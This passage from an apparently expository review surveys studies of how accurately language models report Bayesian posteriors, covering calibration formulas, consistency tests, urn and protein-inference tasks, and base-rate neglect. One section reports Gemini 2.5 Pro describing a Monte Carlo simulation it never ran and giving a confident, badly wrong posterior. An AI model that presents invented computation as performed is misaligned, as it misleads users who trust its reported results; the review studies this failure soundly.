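The two readings err in opposite directions. Software that applied a 50% threshold to the token probabilities would reject both a statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs.

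The written numbers were more consistent but very coarse. All 960 took only eight different values, and 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. Rounding alone need not add much error. If the exact posteriors were evenly spread, a model that rounded perfectly to the nearest 5 points would be off by 1.25 points on average. Rounding is a bigger problem for a study of updating. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise 95% to 96.6%, but a model that never writes anything between 95% and 100% will probably report 95% again, which a researcher could easily mistake for ignoring the evidence.

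The wording and format of the question also changed Qwen's probabilities. With three labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, but Qwen's token probabilities for them differed by 0.106 on average. Its answers to yes-or-no questions differed from its answers to a multiple-choice question by 0.131, and rescaling the three yes-or-no answers to add up to 1 only reduced the gap to 0.085.

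Li, He and Li also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sums of its paired probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Answers to identical requests differed by 0.012, and they estimated that this run-to-run variation would explain a difference from 1 of only 0.013. Most of the inconsistency therefore persisted across runs, and averaging two runs barely changed it.

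Researchers can run these checks without knowing the correct answer, but this limits what the checks can show. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation test perfectly, because its probabilities for a claim and its negation always add up to 100%. Researchers need exact posteriors to find out which reading is closer to the truth.

### From phrase probabilities to a posterior

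Dixon's July 2026 paper treats the probabilities that a model assigns to phrases as instrument readings, which a researcher can convert into posteriors after testing the instrument on known cases.

Before the test, the researcher fixes the prompt, lists the phrases and assigns each one to a state. Each state's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its phrases. Suppose the model in the earlier triage example gives "urgent review" 0.45, "immediate escalation" 0.15, "routine follow-up" 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. The first two phrases both belong to the urgent state, which gets 0.60. Dropping the unmatched 0.05 and rescaling gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information. The researcher still records the 0.05, because rescaling magnifies errors more when the listed phrases cover less of the probability.

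The last step is a formula fitted to cases whose exact posterior is known. With two states it would be a straight line on the log-odds scale:

converted log odds = a × raw log odds + c

Three states give two log ratios, and the formula is linear in both. In the triage example, it might convert 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01. The formula receives only the model's phrase probabilities, not the evidence, so it cannot solve the problem on its own.

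Dixon tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, using 520 invented market scenarios. Each had a prior over three states (bull, bear and crisis), five pieces of evidence and an exact posterior. The models answered with a letter for one of the states, and Dixon took the letters' token probabilities as the raw reading. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the formula, 80 to check choices of method and 100 to set the width of the uncertainty sets, and held out the remaining 100 for the test. The raw scores and accuracy figures below come from Dixon's companion paper on the same data.

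| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, raw | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, converted | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Most probable state correct, raw | 65.2% | 72.0% |
| Most probable state correct, converted | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| Exact posteriors inside the nominal 90% set | 94% | 90% |

The 90% set contains every distribution within a certain Jensen–Shannon divergence of the converted estimate. This distance is calibrated on the 100 reserved scenarios so that about 90% of new cases should fall inside the set. The sets achieve that coverage, but they are very wide. For GPT-4.1-mini, the distance is 0.137, so if the estimate is 50% bull and 50% bear, the set includes every split from about 6% to 94% bull. For GPT-4o-mini, the range is 11% to 89%.

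The companion paper prints one test record in full, the case mentioned earlier in which the raw reading favours the wrong state. The prior was 50% bull, 30% bear and 20% crisis. Earnings were strong, credit spreads tight, funding conditions normal, activity expanding and volatility elevated. The exact posterior was 94.1% bull, but GPT-4.1-mini assigned 97.4% to bear, and GPT-4o-mini also put nearly all its probability on bear. The misleading phrases, about funding and volatility, echo the prompt's definition of the bear state.

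After conversion, the two models' estimates were 80.5% and 77.0% bull. The formula can reverse such a confident answer because it was fitted to correct a general bias against bull. Over the test scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini's raw probability for bull averaged 18%, while the exact posteriors averaged 40%. But any other scenario with the same letter probabilities gets the same converted estimate, even if its evidence favours bear.

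In the July paper, how evenly a model spread its raw probabilities over the letters for the states had almost no correlation with how uncertain the exact posterior was (−0.001, compared with 0.74 after conversion). Dixon also ran every scenario five times at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable token. Differences between the runs accounted for less than 2% of the squared error, so averaging more runs would hardly have reduced it.

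### Does a printed number lose information?

In a separate experiment, Dixon compared phrase probabilities with printed ones from the same model on 200 short market commentaries based on Federal Reserve data. Each commentary had one of four labels: risk-on, mixed, risk-off or unsure. The right label had the highest phrase probability for 88.5% of the commentaries and the highest printed probability for 81.5%. The Brier score was also 0.144 lower for the phrase probabilities (95% interval 0.078 to 0.214).

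The paper concludes that asking a model to print a probability discards information in its distribution over language. That seems right for this task, but the correct answers were labels that someone had checked by hand against written definitions, so the experiment measured confidence in the expected label rather than distance from an exact posterior. The 520 scenarios can't show whether the conclusion holds for exact posteriors, because the models answered them with a letter and never printed a percentage. A better test would collect printed percentages for the same scenarios, fit a formula to them too, and compare both results with the exact posteriors.

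Qwen's written numbers, meanwhile, were more consistent than its token probabilities. I don't see a case yet for preferring one format in general.

### Paraphrase, order and irrelevant text

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior however the evidence is phrased and wherever it appears in the prompt. To test whether the converted estimates also stayed the same, Dixon varied the prompts for 24 scenarios and ran each version twice. After paraphrasing, the estimate stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states instead of after them, those shares fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. The experiment moved the evidence as a block, so it doesn't show what happens when the individual pieces are reordered.

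In a smaller test with 12 scenarios, adding an irrelevant administrative sentence changed the estimates by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.017 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.008 for GPT-4o-mini. With two states, a change from 50% to 68%, for example, has a divergence of 0.017, though the paper calls these changes small.

The estimates did respond to changes in the evidence. Contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs, and leaving evidence out made them much less accurate. This check is needed because a model that always gave the same answer would look perfectly stable.

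Both models are small, date from 2024 and 2025, and answer without a reasoning mode, so their error figures are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The fitted formulas generalize even less. Dixon limits them to the tested model, prompts, states and kind of evidence, and a new version of the model has to be tested again. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for reasoning models, because once a model has written "so bear is most likely", the letter for bear will probably get nearly all the probability, whether the argument supported 60% or 99%. The finding that one model can give conflicting readings does carry over, since Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model, also gave them.

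### Questions asked separately and together

So far each question has stood alone. Software often needs several related probabilities, and those should fit together.

An early test of this was Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For each pair they collected the probabilities of A, of B, of both, of either, and of one without the other, then combined them into sums that must equal zero. One of these is

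P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The reported probabilities were combined in sums that should equal zero. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs came out close to zero. Sums with more plus signs came out positive, by an amount that depended on the surplus of plus signs. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that every answer is pulled towards 50%. Suppose a model reports 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. If the true sum is 30% + 20% − 50% = 0, the model's answers give 34% + 26% − 50% = 10%. When there are equal numbers of plus and minus signs, the added 0.1s cancel, so the sum is zero and doesn't reveal the bias.

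Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times at temperature 1, where a model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The answers varied most when their average was near 50%. Models with more parameters were more consistent on both measures. The finding is now mostly out of date as a description of what models can do, because Li, He and Li cite a later study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 100%.

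Filbry and colleagues used a stricter test, the *Dutch book*, which is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. Someone with those probabilities should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a Democrat wins and 55 cents for one that pays $1 if a non-Democrat wins. The two tickets together cost $1.05 and exactly one of them will pay $1, so the buyer loses 5 cents whoever wins.

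The same model gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. These are inconsistent, because whenever Russia controls at least 75% it also controls at least 70%. A bettor who acted on them would buy a ticket paying $1 on the second outcome for 80 cents and sell one on the first for 60 cents. The bettor would lose $1.20 if Russia controlled at least 70% but less than 75%, and 20 cents otherwise.

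The test had 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%, a harder condition must not get a higher probability than an easier one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newer open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, and Qwen-2.5-32B, an older model without reasoning. The violation rates above 50% mentioned earlier came from asking each question in a separate conversation. When the questions were asked in a single dialogue, so that the model had its earlier answers in context, the rate was 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

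The rates need careful interpretation because any mismatch counts as a violation, even one of a single point. The models ran at temperature 0.7, so random variation alone could break a rule. A few of the paired questions also don't correspond exactly. In one pair, the supposed complement of Elon Musk being removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 is that he still has the job on January 1, 2027, but he could resign. Some of the gaps are too large to explain this way, though. Gemini gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan in one conversation and 88% to its absence in another.

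Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no set of probabilities that persists between conversations. This is plausible, and it means that consistency within a dialogue is weak evidence of accuracy. A model that has just answered 35% only has to subtract from 100 to get 65%. If the dialogue had started with the other question, the consistent pair might have been 12% and 88%.

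### What a study has to fix and disclose

An error figure depends on both the model and the way of asking. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing from token probabilities to written numbers cut the average inconsistency from 0.293 to 0.122. A study comparing two models therefore has to use the same format for both or show that the format makes little difference. It also has to name the exact version of each model, the temperature and whether reasoning was on.

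Papers should include the full prompt, showing where the evidence appears and whether earlier questions and answers remained in the model's context. Researchers who try several wordings should use separate cases to choose one before running the test set. If they keep whichever wording scores best on the test set, the published error will be too low.

Studies should also say how they turned replies into numbers. In the 20 Questions game, Filbry and colleagues recorded 50% whenever a written answer had the wrong format. Fewer than one in a thousand answers did, so this had little effect. But if the exact posterior were 9.2% and 5% of answers had the wrong format, recording those answers as 50% would add 2 percentage points to the mean absolute error.

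Papers also need to say whether they score repeated answers individually or average them first. If the exact posterior is 50% and a model alternates between 40% and 60%, the mean absolute error is 10 percentage points for single answers and zero for their average. Repeats also shouldn't be counted as new cases. Dixon's 100 test scenarios produced 500 measurements per model, but the errors were nearly identical within each scenario, so treating all 500 as independent would make the margins of error about 2.2 times too narrow.

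The most useful addition is to test at least some of the cases with a second wording or format. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the mean absolute error by 3 points, a 2-point difference between models is not worth interpreting.

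## Accuracy when the prior and likelihoods are given

When a model gets a fully specified problem wrong, a researcher can often find the step where the mistake happened. In one such problem, cup A holds two light marbles for every dark one, and cup B holds two dark marbles for every light one. Someone secretly picks a cup, with a one-in-three chance of picking A, and draws four marbles from it, replacing each before drawing the next. Three are light and one is dark. What is the probability that they came from cup A?

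The model has to find the quantities in the text, choose the rule that combines them, do the arithmetic, normalise, and report the result. Suppose some marbles are drawn from one of two cups, and the prior probability is 1/3 for cup A and 2/3 for cup B. The probability of drawing these marbles in this order is 8/81 from cup A and 2/81 from cup B. Multiplying by the priors gives 8/243 and 4/243. These don't add up to 1, so the model divides each by their sum, which gives cup A a posterior of 8/12, or 67%. Some mistakes lead to recognisable wrong answers. For cup A, a model that leaves out the prior reports 80%, one that ignores the marbles reports 33%, and one that stops before normalising reports 3%.

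### Urn experiments from GPT-3.5 to o1

Psychologists and economists have tested people on problems like this since the 1960s. The cups above come from a 2009 experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, who asked 22 people at the University of Virginia for the probability of cup A. The prior was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 and the sample had up to four marbles, so the exact posteriors ran from 3% to 97%. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave the same problems to three generations of OpenAI models. They ran each model at many temperatures, counted each one as a separate subject, and let the model reason in writing before it answered.

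Mu and colleagues' main measure, *decision efficiency*, scores choices instead of percentages. It is a subject's chance of picking the right cup divided by the chance that someone using Bayes' rule would have. If the exact posterior for cup A is 52%, picking B lowers the chance of being right only from 52% to 48%. If the posterior is 95%, the same mistake lowers the chance from 95% to 5%. Efficiency penalises the second mistake far more, while a count of correct choices treats them equally. Holt and Smith's subjects reported a probability and never chose a cup, so Mu and colleagues assume that anyone who reported more than 50% for cup A would have chosen it.

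| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| R² of reports on exact posteriors | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| Calculation noise in two groups of subjects | 2.1 and 2.8 | 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.0025 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.9 |

GPT-3.5's efficiency was 21.9% lower than the human figure, and GPT-4o's was 3.5% higher. GPT-3.5's efficiency of 75% makes it look more accurate than it was, because tossing a coin would score about 71% if all the combinations of prior and sample size were equally common. A straight-line relation with the exact posterior accounted for less than 1% of the variation in GPT-3.5's reports (R² below 0.01). One of the probabilities it reported was 2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Mu and colleagues also ran a limited test of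 o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and found an efficiency close to 100%.

Neither efficiency nor R² measures how far the reports are from the exact posteriors. The hedging model from the earlier four-case table would score 100% on both, even though each of its reports is halfway between the exact posterior and 50%.

The estimates of calculation noise are closer to a measure of error. Mu and colleagues fitted a formula to the reports on the log-odds scale, with separate weights for the prior and the evidence. The noise is the standard deviation of the formula's residuals. When the exact posterior is 50%, an upward error of one standard deviation produces a report of 94% for the noisier GPT-3.5 subjects, 83% for the noisier GPT-4 subjects and 60% for the noisier GPT-4o subjects. These figures leave out systematic errors, which the formula absorbs into its weights.

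A little under half of the GPT-4o subjects had almost no noise. The others averaged about twice the temperature, so some of GPT-4o's remaining error came from random text sampling rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

### Which step failed

Mu and colleagues tried to find which step of the reasoning goes wrong in another classic experiment. Subjects see six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and choose the more probable cage. Two thirds of the balls in cage A carry the letter N, compared with half of those in cage B, and the roll of a ten-sided die determines the prior. The researchers had a newer model, o3-mini, mark the mistakes in 500 written answers from each of the three models. One answer can contain several mistakes.

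| Share of answers with the mistake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread what the cages contain | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Left out the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Left out the sample | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Miscalculated a likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Got the posterior or its odds wrong | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Chose against its own calculation | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
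| Chose the less probable cage | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

All three models had little trouble reading the problem. GPT-3.5 usually chose the wrong rule, comparing how likely the sample would be if it came from each cage but ignoring that one cage was more probable from the start, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. GPT-4 almost always used both the prior and the sample, but got a likelihood wrong in two out of three answers.

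GPT-4 gave the wrong posterior 72% of the time but chose the wrong cage only 14% of the time, because a wrong posterior on the correct side of 50% still leads to the correct choice. Studies that score only choices can therefore make a model look much better at updating than it is.

GPT-4o did most of the arithmetic correctly but sometimes made a choice that contradicted the result. In one answer it calculated a posterior of 2612736/4200459 (62%) for cage A and then chose cage B. A person also checked 50 of GPT-4o's answers. Of the 17 that left the posterior as a fraction, 7 ended in a choice that contradicted it. That is 14% of the 50, so the 4.6% from o3-mini may be too low.

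Changing the story around the numbers made little difference. When Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish, GPT-4o chose correctly in 92 of 100 trials instead of 94, and neither older model's results changed significantly.

Other problem sets state the quantities in ordinary prose, which makes them harder to find. Filbry and colleagues list two that also specify enough to determine an exact answer: *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, by Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025), and *QUITE*, by Schrader and colleagues (2024).

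### The right hypothesis with the wrong probability

ProteinWorld, the set of invented protein problems that Filbry and colleagues published in 2026, has eight hypotheses instead of two and needs much harder arithmetic than the marble problem, which needs only fractions. In its simple version, each protein class has eight measurable attributes, each following a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the class. A laboratory test reveals the exact value of one attribute. The model receives the prior, all the means and variances, and every test result so far in the prompt, and must report a probability for each class.

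The researchers built five such worlds and ran the model eight times in each, once with each of the eight classes as the hidden truth, for a total of 40 runs. In every run the model chose up to six tests, one at a time, and reported a new posterior after each. A program computed the exact posterior from the same test results, so the comparison between the two posteriors doesn't depend on which tests the model chose.

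They tested five open-weight models without reasoning, so each model had to write the eight percentages immediately. Two were older models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The other three, from 2026, were Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-35B and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. None of the five was accurate. The divergence from the exact posterior became large after only a few tests, even though a short formula gives the answer.

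In one case typical of the newer models' errors, four classes had equal prior probabilities and a single test gave a reading of −1.4657.

| Protein | Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Thalassogen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Cryovitin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without reasoning, Gemma correctly ruled out two proteins and put the other two in the right order. But the reading was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, while Gemma's report implies a ratio of only 1.8. A laboratory could have used the report to choose which protein to investigate first, but if it planned to stop testing once a protein reached 95% probability, it would have continued unnecessarily.

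Filbry and colleagues report that, with reasoning off, the stronger models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did no better than guessing, even about which protein was most probable. An evaluation that checked only the top answer would distinguish the two groups but would not detect that both give inaccurate probabilities.

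The paper summarises posterior accuracy only as KL divergence, which doesn't give the size of a typical error in percentage points. With the individual posteriors, readers could calculate both that size and the calibration error for the same reports.

### What reasoning changed

Turning on reasoning in the three newer models brought the average divergence in the simple version close to zero, whether a model had seen one test result or six. The models wrote their percentages in the same format with and without reasoning, so the format can't explain the improvement.

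In its written reasoning on the four-protein case, Gemma copied the means and variances from the prompt, wrote down the formula for the bell curve, and calculated the density for each protein. For Xylocorein, it squared the distance between the reading and the mean, divided by twice the variance to get 0.5408, took the exponential, and reached a density of 0.354. It then applied the prior and normalised. The result matched the exact posterior to three decimal places.

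Filbry and colleagues found two kinds of remaining failure in such transcripts. Some models made arithmetic errors, and others reached their limit on reasoning text before normalising and reported a half-updated distribution. None of the transcripts showed a misunderstanding of Bayes' rule. GPT-4o had also mostly understood the rule but still got about a fifth of its posteriors wrong on an easier problem, so the newer models do better largely because they do the arithmetic more carefully.

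After reaching a correct posterior, the models kept rechecking it for thousands of tokens unless something interrupted them. This extra computation matters little for one question, but an agent that updates after every experiment repeats it each time.

### The cost in final success

Filbry and colleagues measured the combined effect of wrong posteriors and the badly chosen tests they lead to by comparing the models with a second program, which used Bayes' rule both to update and to choose the most informative test. By the end, the program assigned the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any model did without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program throughout.

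Like absolute distance from the outcome, this score rewards reports that are too extreme. If the exact posteriors of two proteins are 60% and 40%, reporting those figures puts an average of 52% on the truth, while reporting 100% for the more likely protein puts an average of 60% on it. Filbry and colleagues expect a model that jumps to conclusions to lose in the long run, but it will do so only if its bad choices of test lower its score more than its overconfident reports raise it. The deficits of 30 points are therefore good evidence of a real problem, but a deficit of zero would be weak evidence of accurate posteriors unless the divergence were also near zero.

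The same researchers ran this comparison on their game of 20 Questions, with 40 animals as hidden answers. The model listed its own candidates and chose the questions. To compute the reference, the researchers asked the model separately how likely each answer to each question was for each animal, then multiplied the probabilities. Because the reference also came from the model, the comparison tests only whether the model is consistent with itself.

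Models without reasoning were inconsistent here too, and the weakest had a success rate near zero at the end of the game. Reasoning reduced the divergence for all three newer models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The improvement was smaller than on the proteins. Multiplying a few probabilities near 0 or 1 is easy, so the models probably struggle with judging an animal against a dozen answers at once.

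### When no formula gives the posterior

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, one attribute may now depend on the square of another, and a test returns a noisy reading that mixes several attributes. The probability of a reading for a given protein is an average over all the attribute values the protein could have, and this average has no exact expression. The standard remedy is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which generates many random examples of each protein and averages the probability of the reading over them.

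Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly, identified without a hint that the problem had no exact solution, and proposed Monte Carlo simulation. It had no way to run a simulation, but its reasoning summary described drawing the samples and getting a reliable estimate, and it then reported a posterior. The table shows one such case, with two test results and equal priors.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
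|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

The invented simulation gave 85% to a protein whose posterior is 26%. Readers can't tell from a number such as 84.7% that no calculation produced it, and the sound reasoning before it makes the answer more convincing. Gemma-4-31B avoided this fault by noticing that it couldn't run code and approximating the posterior by hand.

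When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it approximated too. It ruled out two of the proteins on the grounds that the second result required a positive value of one attribute, for which both have a negative average. But individual proteins vary around their average, and the correct combined probability for those two is 42%.

Of the two failures, the invented simulation has the larger average error over the four proteins, at 29 percentage points against 21 for the approximation. But the approximation has the larger KL divergence, about 4.9 against 1.1, because of the two reports of 0%. Filbry and colleagues replace those zeros with one in a million. Using one in a thousand instead would lower the 4.9 to about 2.0.

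They justify the heavy penalty on the grounds that later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. This is true when an agent uses each posterior as its next prior. In ProteinWorld, however, each request includes the original prior and all results so far, so a model can recover from a mistaken zero, although it may have wasted a test in the meantime.

With access to a Python interpreter, Gemini wrote a correct program that simulated a million examples of each protein, and no probability in the table differed from the reference by more than 1.4 points. Some of that difference is probably error in the reference, which used only 30,000 samples per protein. Across all runs with the interpreter, the divergence and the deficit in final success both fell to nearly zero. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with these tools may no longer need outside software to keep track of their probabilities.

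These results cover medium-sized open models and one commercial model that was already a generation old when the results appeared. Current frontier models are stronger at mathematics, so they probably err less on problems of this kind than the tested models did with reasoning on.

### Inferring a hidden quantity and predicting from it

A posterior is often only a step towards a forecast. A streaming service, for example, infers what kind of viewer someone is to predict which films they will like. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested both the inference and the forecast on seven older open-weight models without reasoning: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They presented the evidence piece by piece over a conversation. At intervals they asked a multiple-choice question and read the token probabilities of the answer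 letters, rotating which letter stood for which answer to cancel any preference for particular letters.

In the first of three tasks, the model predicts the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias, given up to 100 earlier flips. If every bias is equally probable beforehand, the exact probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it is 76/102, or 74.5%. All the models' predictions tended to move in the right direction as evidence came in. Those of the small models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the large models often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

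Here the paper does give mean absolute errors, which for Llama 3 8B ranged from 6.6 to 24.9 percentage points across coins with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of heads. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average error over the three coins was 26.4 points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message, and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message. A model that always answered 50% would have an error of about 18 points, so Qwen did only slightly better than that at best, and much worse with one flip per message.

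The errors of the larger models are harder to interpret. The models must predict the next flip and can answer only A or B. As with yes-or-no questions, a model that correctly computed a 75% chance of heads could still put all its token probability on the letter for heads, and Samanta and colleagues would record an error of about 25 points. They interpret the extreme values as overreaction to the evidence. That may be right, but the experiment can't distinguish a wrong estimate from a correct one followed by a choice of the more likely side. The prompt also omits the assumption that all biases are equally probable, so a model that assumed most coins are nearly fair would differ from the reference early on without making a mistake.

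An earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025), reported more favourable results. According to Samanta and colleagues, it found that models approach the exact posterior after enough flips, and that the remaining error comes from the models' prior. They think such close agreement with the exact posterior depends heavily on circumstances.

The second task involves both stages. The researchers sorted real film viewers into four types by taste, such as fans of dark thrillers or family films, and replaced film titles and genres with meaningless labels. The model receives a new viewer's ratings of up to 50 films, then gives a probability for each type and for each possible rating of one more film. The paper measures error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two hypotheses,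 it equals the ordinary absolute error. A distance of 45 means that 45 percentage points of probability would have to move for the model's distribution to match the correct one.

| Model | Distance for viewer type | Distance for rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
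| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The models that were better at inferring the viewer's type were generally worse at predicting the rating (rank correlation −0.79). In Bayesian inference, the probability of a four-star rating is calculated from the type probabilities, by multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type gives four stars and adding up the results. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more about the viewer but do not reliably use what they learn. Telling a model which type it had found most probable improved its rating predictions only modestly, and only in some cases.

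The second stage is much harder than the formula suggests because the prompt omits two things the reference calculation uses. It lists each type's average rating for the 50 films but leaves out the film to be predicted, so that the model can't look up the answer. It also omits how widely ratings vary around the average. Even a model that was certain of the viewer's type would have to guess how that type rates an unfamiliar film from labels such as "Feature D". All the models lacked this information, so its absence alone doesn't explain why the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. But larger models may concentrate their token probability on the single most plausible rating, as they may have done with the coin, which would put them further from a reference that spreads probability over several ratings.

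The third task has no exact posterior. Models judged 100 disputes from a Reddit forum and the urgency of 100 medical cases, based on facts that a simulated speaker described in a particular style. For the medical cases, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true style, such as exaggerating or playing down symptoms, but their error on urgency hardly fell as the patient reported more symptoms. Even when the patient described everything accurately, the seven models misclassified between 54% and 95% of the cases in the second most urgent of the four categories, often as emergencies.

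## How models misweigh the prior and the evidence

In the bingo-cage experiment, GPT-3.5 usually ignored which cage was more probable from the start, so in effect it gave the prior a weight of zero. Most errors are less extreme. A model may use the prior but not enough, or move in the direction of the evidence but too far. Researchers who study human judgment describe such errors with two weights:

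reported log odds = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The formula reduces to Bayes' rule when a and b are both 1. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), a study of human subjects, credits the formula to a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether.

For the woman with a 1% prior, the prior log odds are −4.60, and a positive mammogram adds 2.30. A negative mammogram subtracts 2.21, because 10% of women with cancer test negative and so do 91% of women without it. The table shows the probability of cancer that someone using each pair of weights would give her.

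| Weight on prior (a) | Weight on evidence (b) | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 2 | 50.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 90.9% | 9.9% |

*Base-rate neglect* means giving the prior a weight below 1. *Conservatism* means giving the evidence a weight below 1, and *overreaction* means giving it a weight above 1. Many authors use "conservatism" more loosely, for any report that stays too close to the prior. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that this pattern alone does not show whether the prior has too much weight or the evidence too little.

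The final probability can also give a wrong impression of how someone weighed the prior and the evidence. Someone who gives each half its proper weight reports 24.1% after a positive test, which is much too high even though they underuse the evidence. Cancer is rare enough here that underweighting the prior raises the answer more than underweighting the evidence lowers it.

One answer is never enough to identify both weights. Halving the weight on the prior and doubling the weight on the evidence both give a report of about 50% after a positive test. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that the two errors are mathematically indistinguishable with a single prior and a single piece of evidence. A negative test separates them, because halving the weight on the prior would then give a report of 1.1% and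 doubling the weight on the evidence would give 0.01%. A researcher can also ask about a case with a 50% prior. The log odds of that prior are zero, so its weight has no effect and any error comes from the evidence. With many cases, a researcher can estimate both weights by linear regression, provided that the priors and the likelihood ratios vary independently.

Human weights differ a lot from study to study. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), subjects' average weight on the prior was 0.45, close to the halved weight in the table. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), the weights were 0.68 on the prior and 2.20 on the evidence, so subjects neglected the base rate and overreacted. Howe and colleagues had people draw a whole probability distribution for the share of red chips in a bag, before and after seeing five chips. As a group, these people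 ignored their own priors completely and gave the evidence a weight of 0.55. When the experimenters supplied a prior, the weights were 0.39 and 0.48. (Their weight on the prior mixes it with a flat distribution, so it isn't exactly comparable with a.)

A language model can also ignore the prior completely. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training small models in mathematics, describes a model that was asked which of two machines made a defective item. Machine A makes 60% of the items, and 5% of its output is defective. Machine B makes 40%, and 3% of its output is defective. The model left out the production shares and answered 5/8 for machine A, when the correct answer is 5/7. It then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, which they would do whatever the prior. The error here is only 9 percentage points. If machine A made 1% of the items, the same shortcut would still give 62.5%, but the correct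 answer would be 1.7%. Complete neglect of the prior can therefore go unnoticed in a test set with priors near 50%.

### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the prior from the update. They gave small open models unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to sum to 1. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and small versions of Gemma 2 and Phi.

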